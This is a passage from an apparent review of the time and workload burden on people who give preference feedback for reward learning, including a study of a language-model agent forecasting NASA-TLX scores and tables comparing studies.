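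The formulas describe only the time spent deciding, but the recorded time for a clip comparison also includes watching the clips. Suppose watching takes 6 seconds and deciding between equal clips takes 2. If the clips' rewards differ by 6, the recorded time falls from 8 seconds to 6.7. On the DROPJ screen, times varied with a standard deviation of 5.8 seconds, so it would take about 300 answers for each kind of pair to detect that change reliably. Starting the timer when the clips end would help, as long as people don't replay them.

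Average response times over many people or queries can be informative, but a single slow answer is weak evidence of why the person was slow. Showing people some pairs of clips more than once could help identify the reason. If a clip is hard to follow, they will probably be slow each time but give the same answer. If they have no clear preference, they will probably be slow each time and sometimes change their answer. If a phone call interrupted them, they will probably be slow only once.

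Using time to measure burden can also conflict with using it to infer preferences. If a person slows down because they are tired, the software would treat the delay as indecision and give their answers less weight.

### Forecasting workload with simulated users

Kuo and colleagues tested whether a language-model agent could predict NASA-TLX scores before anyone does the task. They recruited 162 people, 54 for each of three tasks: writing an email from information in an attachment, buying items on a mock website, and solving a mystery with a chatbot. Everyone did a basic version and two harder ones, one with a more complex task and one with badly presented information. On the badly presented website, for example, item names appeared only when the pointer was over them.

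The agent, based on Gemini 3.1 Pro, made forecasts in four ways, taking the role of either an AI or a human and either reading the task materials or carrying out the task. Its forecasts were closest to people's scores when it took the human role and carried out the task. The table compares these forecasts with people's scores, using the sum of the six scales, which ranges from 0 to 600.

| Task | Rated by | Basic version | More complex | Badly presented |
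|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email | people | 287.9 | 317.6 | 308.4 |
| | agent | 57.2 | 92.2 | 111.5 |
| Website | people | 121.7 | 158.4 | 200.7 |
| | agent | 118.8 | 184.7 | 150.3 |
| Chatbot | people | 276.5 | 344.9 | 314.4 |
| | agent | 102.2 | 137.9 | 133.2 |

The correlation with people's scores reached 0.83 in the chatbot task. The calculation treats each of the six scales as a separate point, so an agent would achieve some of that correlation just by rating computer work as more mentally than physically demanding.

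The agent noticed that both harder versions were harder. But for the website, it found complexity worse than bad presentation, while people found the opposite. The agent also reversed people's order for the email, although the difference in people's scores was not statistically significant. Claude Opus 5 and GPT 5.5 gave the same reversed order for the email. The agent's explanations for the website never mentioned the hidden item names.

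The agent also rated the workload of the basic email at a fifth of what people reported. Adjusting its scores with a straight-line formula reduced the errors, but Kuo and colleagues fitted the formula to the same human scores they used to test it, which someone with a new screen wouldn't have.

Kuo and colleagues say that the method is not meant to replace user studies, and their results support this. For the website, the agent got the same kind of question wrong that a designer would ask when comparing whether a list of reasons is more tiring than a text box. The tasks also didn't include judging hundreds of similar clips, where boredom may cause much of the burden. Simulated users could still help a designer find obvious problems before paying people to test the screen.

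### The studies side by side

The next table gives the figures from studies with real people, with a dash where a figure is missing. The seconds per query for Lyu and colleagues are the total time divided by 115 pairs, including repeats.

| Study | People | Queries per person | Seconds per query | Total time | Questionnaire | Measure of answer quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues | — | 700 per robot task, 5,500 per game (shared) | 3–5 | 30 min to 5 h | — | agent's reward |
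| JPAL-HA, on a computer | 8 | 27 | 8.3 | 3 min 45 s | none | — |
| JPAL-HA, with a robot | 8 | 27 | 11.3 | 5 min 4 s | none | — |
| DROPJ, one safety reason | 2 | 500 | 7.9 and 8.1 | about 66 min | none | car's score, driving on grass, agreement |
| Lyu and colleagues, plain screen | 21 | 115 | 11.7 | 22 min 30 s | own questions | consistency |
| Lyu and colleagues, FARPLS | 21 | 115 | 16.3 | 31 min 17 s | own questions | consistency |
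| Kompatscher and colleagues, each tool | 10 | — | — | 21 min | own questions | robot's reward |
| Holk and colleagues, with text box | 20 | 20 | — | about 25 min | — | robot's reward |
| Suh and colleagues, each interface | 14 | 1 long run | — | up to 20 min | NASA-TLX, 0–20 | — |
| *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* | 8 | 159 and/or 115 | — | about 1 h | NASA-TLX, 1–7 | robot's reward |

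Seconds per query can't rank the interfaces, because the clips, tasks and people all differ. Only the rows for Lyu and colleagues are complete, and even these measure consistency rather than what a robot learned. Of the two studies that used NASA-TLX, only the one by Suh and colleagues compared two interfaces, and it didn't measure accuracy.

### Burden per unit of improvement

In the car-racing study, asking for a reason added about half a second per query, or about four minutes over 500 queries. A user could answer about 34 more plain comparisons in that time. Asking for reasons is the better use of the time only if the car learned more from them than it would have from those extra comparisons.

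When feedback included reasons, the share of steps on grass or kerb fell from 6.3% to zero. This took four extra minutes of work, or about 40 seconds per percentage point. But the car's score also fell by 13%, so for anyone who cares mainly about speed, the extra work made the result worse. The designer has to decide which improvement matters before calculating the ratio of work to improvement.

A comparison at equal time would also answer the question about the 34 extra comparisons. Kazantzidis and colleagues plotted their results against minutes spent answering. After 40 minutes, only the car trained with reasons was notably good at staying off the grass, so giving reasons seems to have been worth the time, at least for this labeller. Kompatscher and colleagues also compared their tools at equal time. FARPLS can't be assessed this way without training a robot on the answers.

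A single ratio can also mislead, because the first ten minutes of feedback usually improve an agent more than the last ten, so a method tested in short sessions will look more efficient than one tested in long ones. It is better to report the whole curve of performance against feedback time, along with the time needed to reach a standard set in advance, such as driving on grass for less than 1% of steps. That time should include instructions, waiting and discarded answers, totalled across all participants.

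Designers should report workload scores next to this curve rather than multiply them into it, because nobody knows how to convert NASA-TLX points into minutes. If two screens reach the standard in an hour and the same people rate one at 30 and the other at 55, the one rated 30 is the better choice. If the less tiring screen takes twice as long, the designer can ask the people who would use it which screen they'd prefer.
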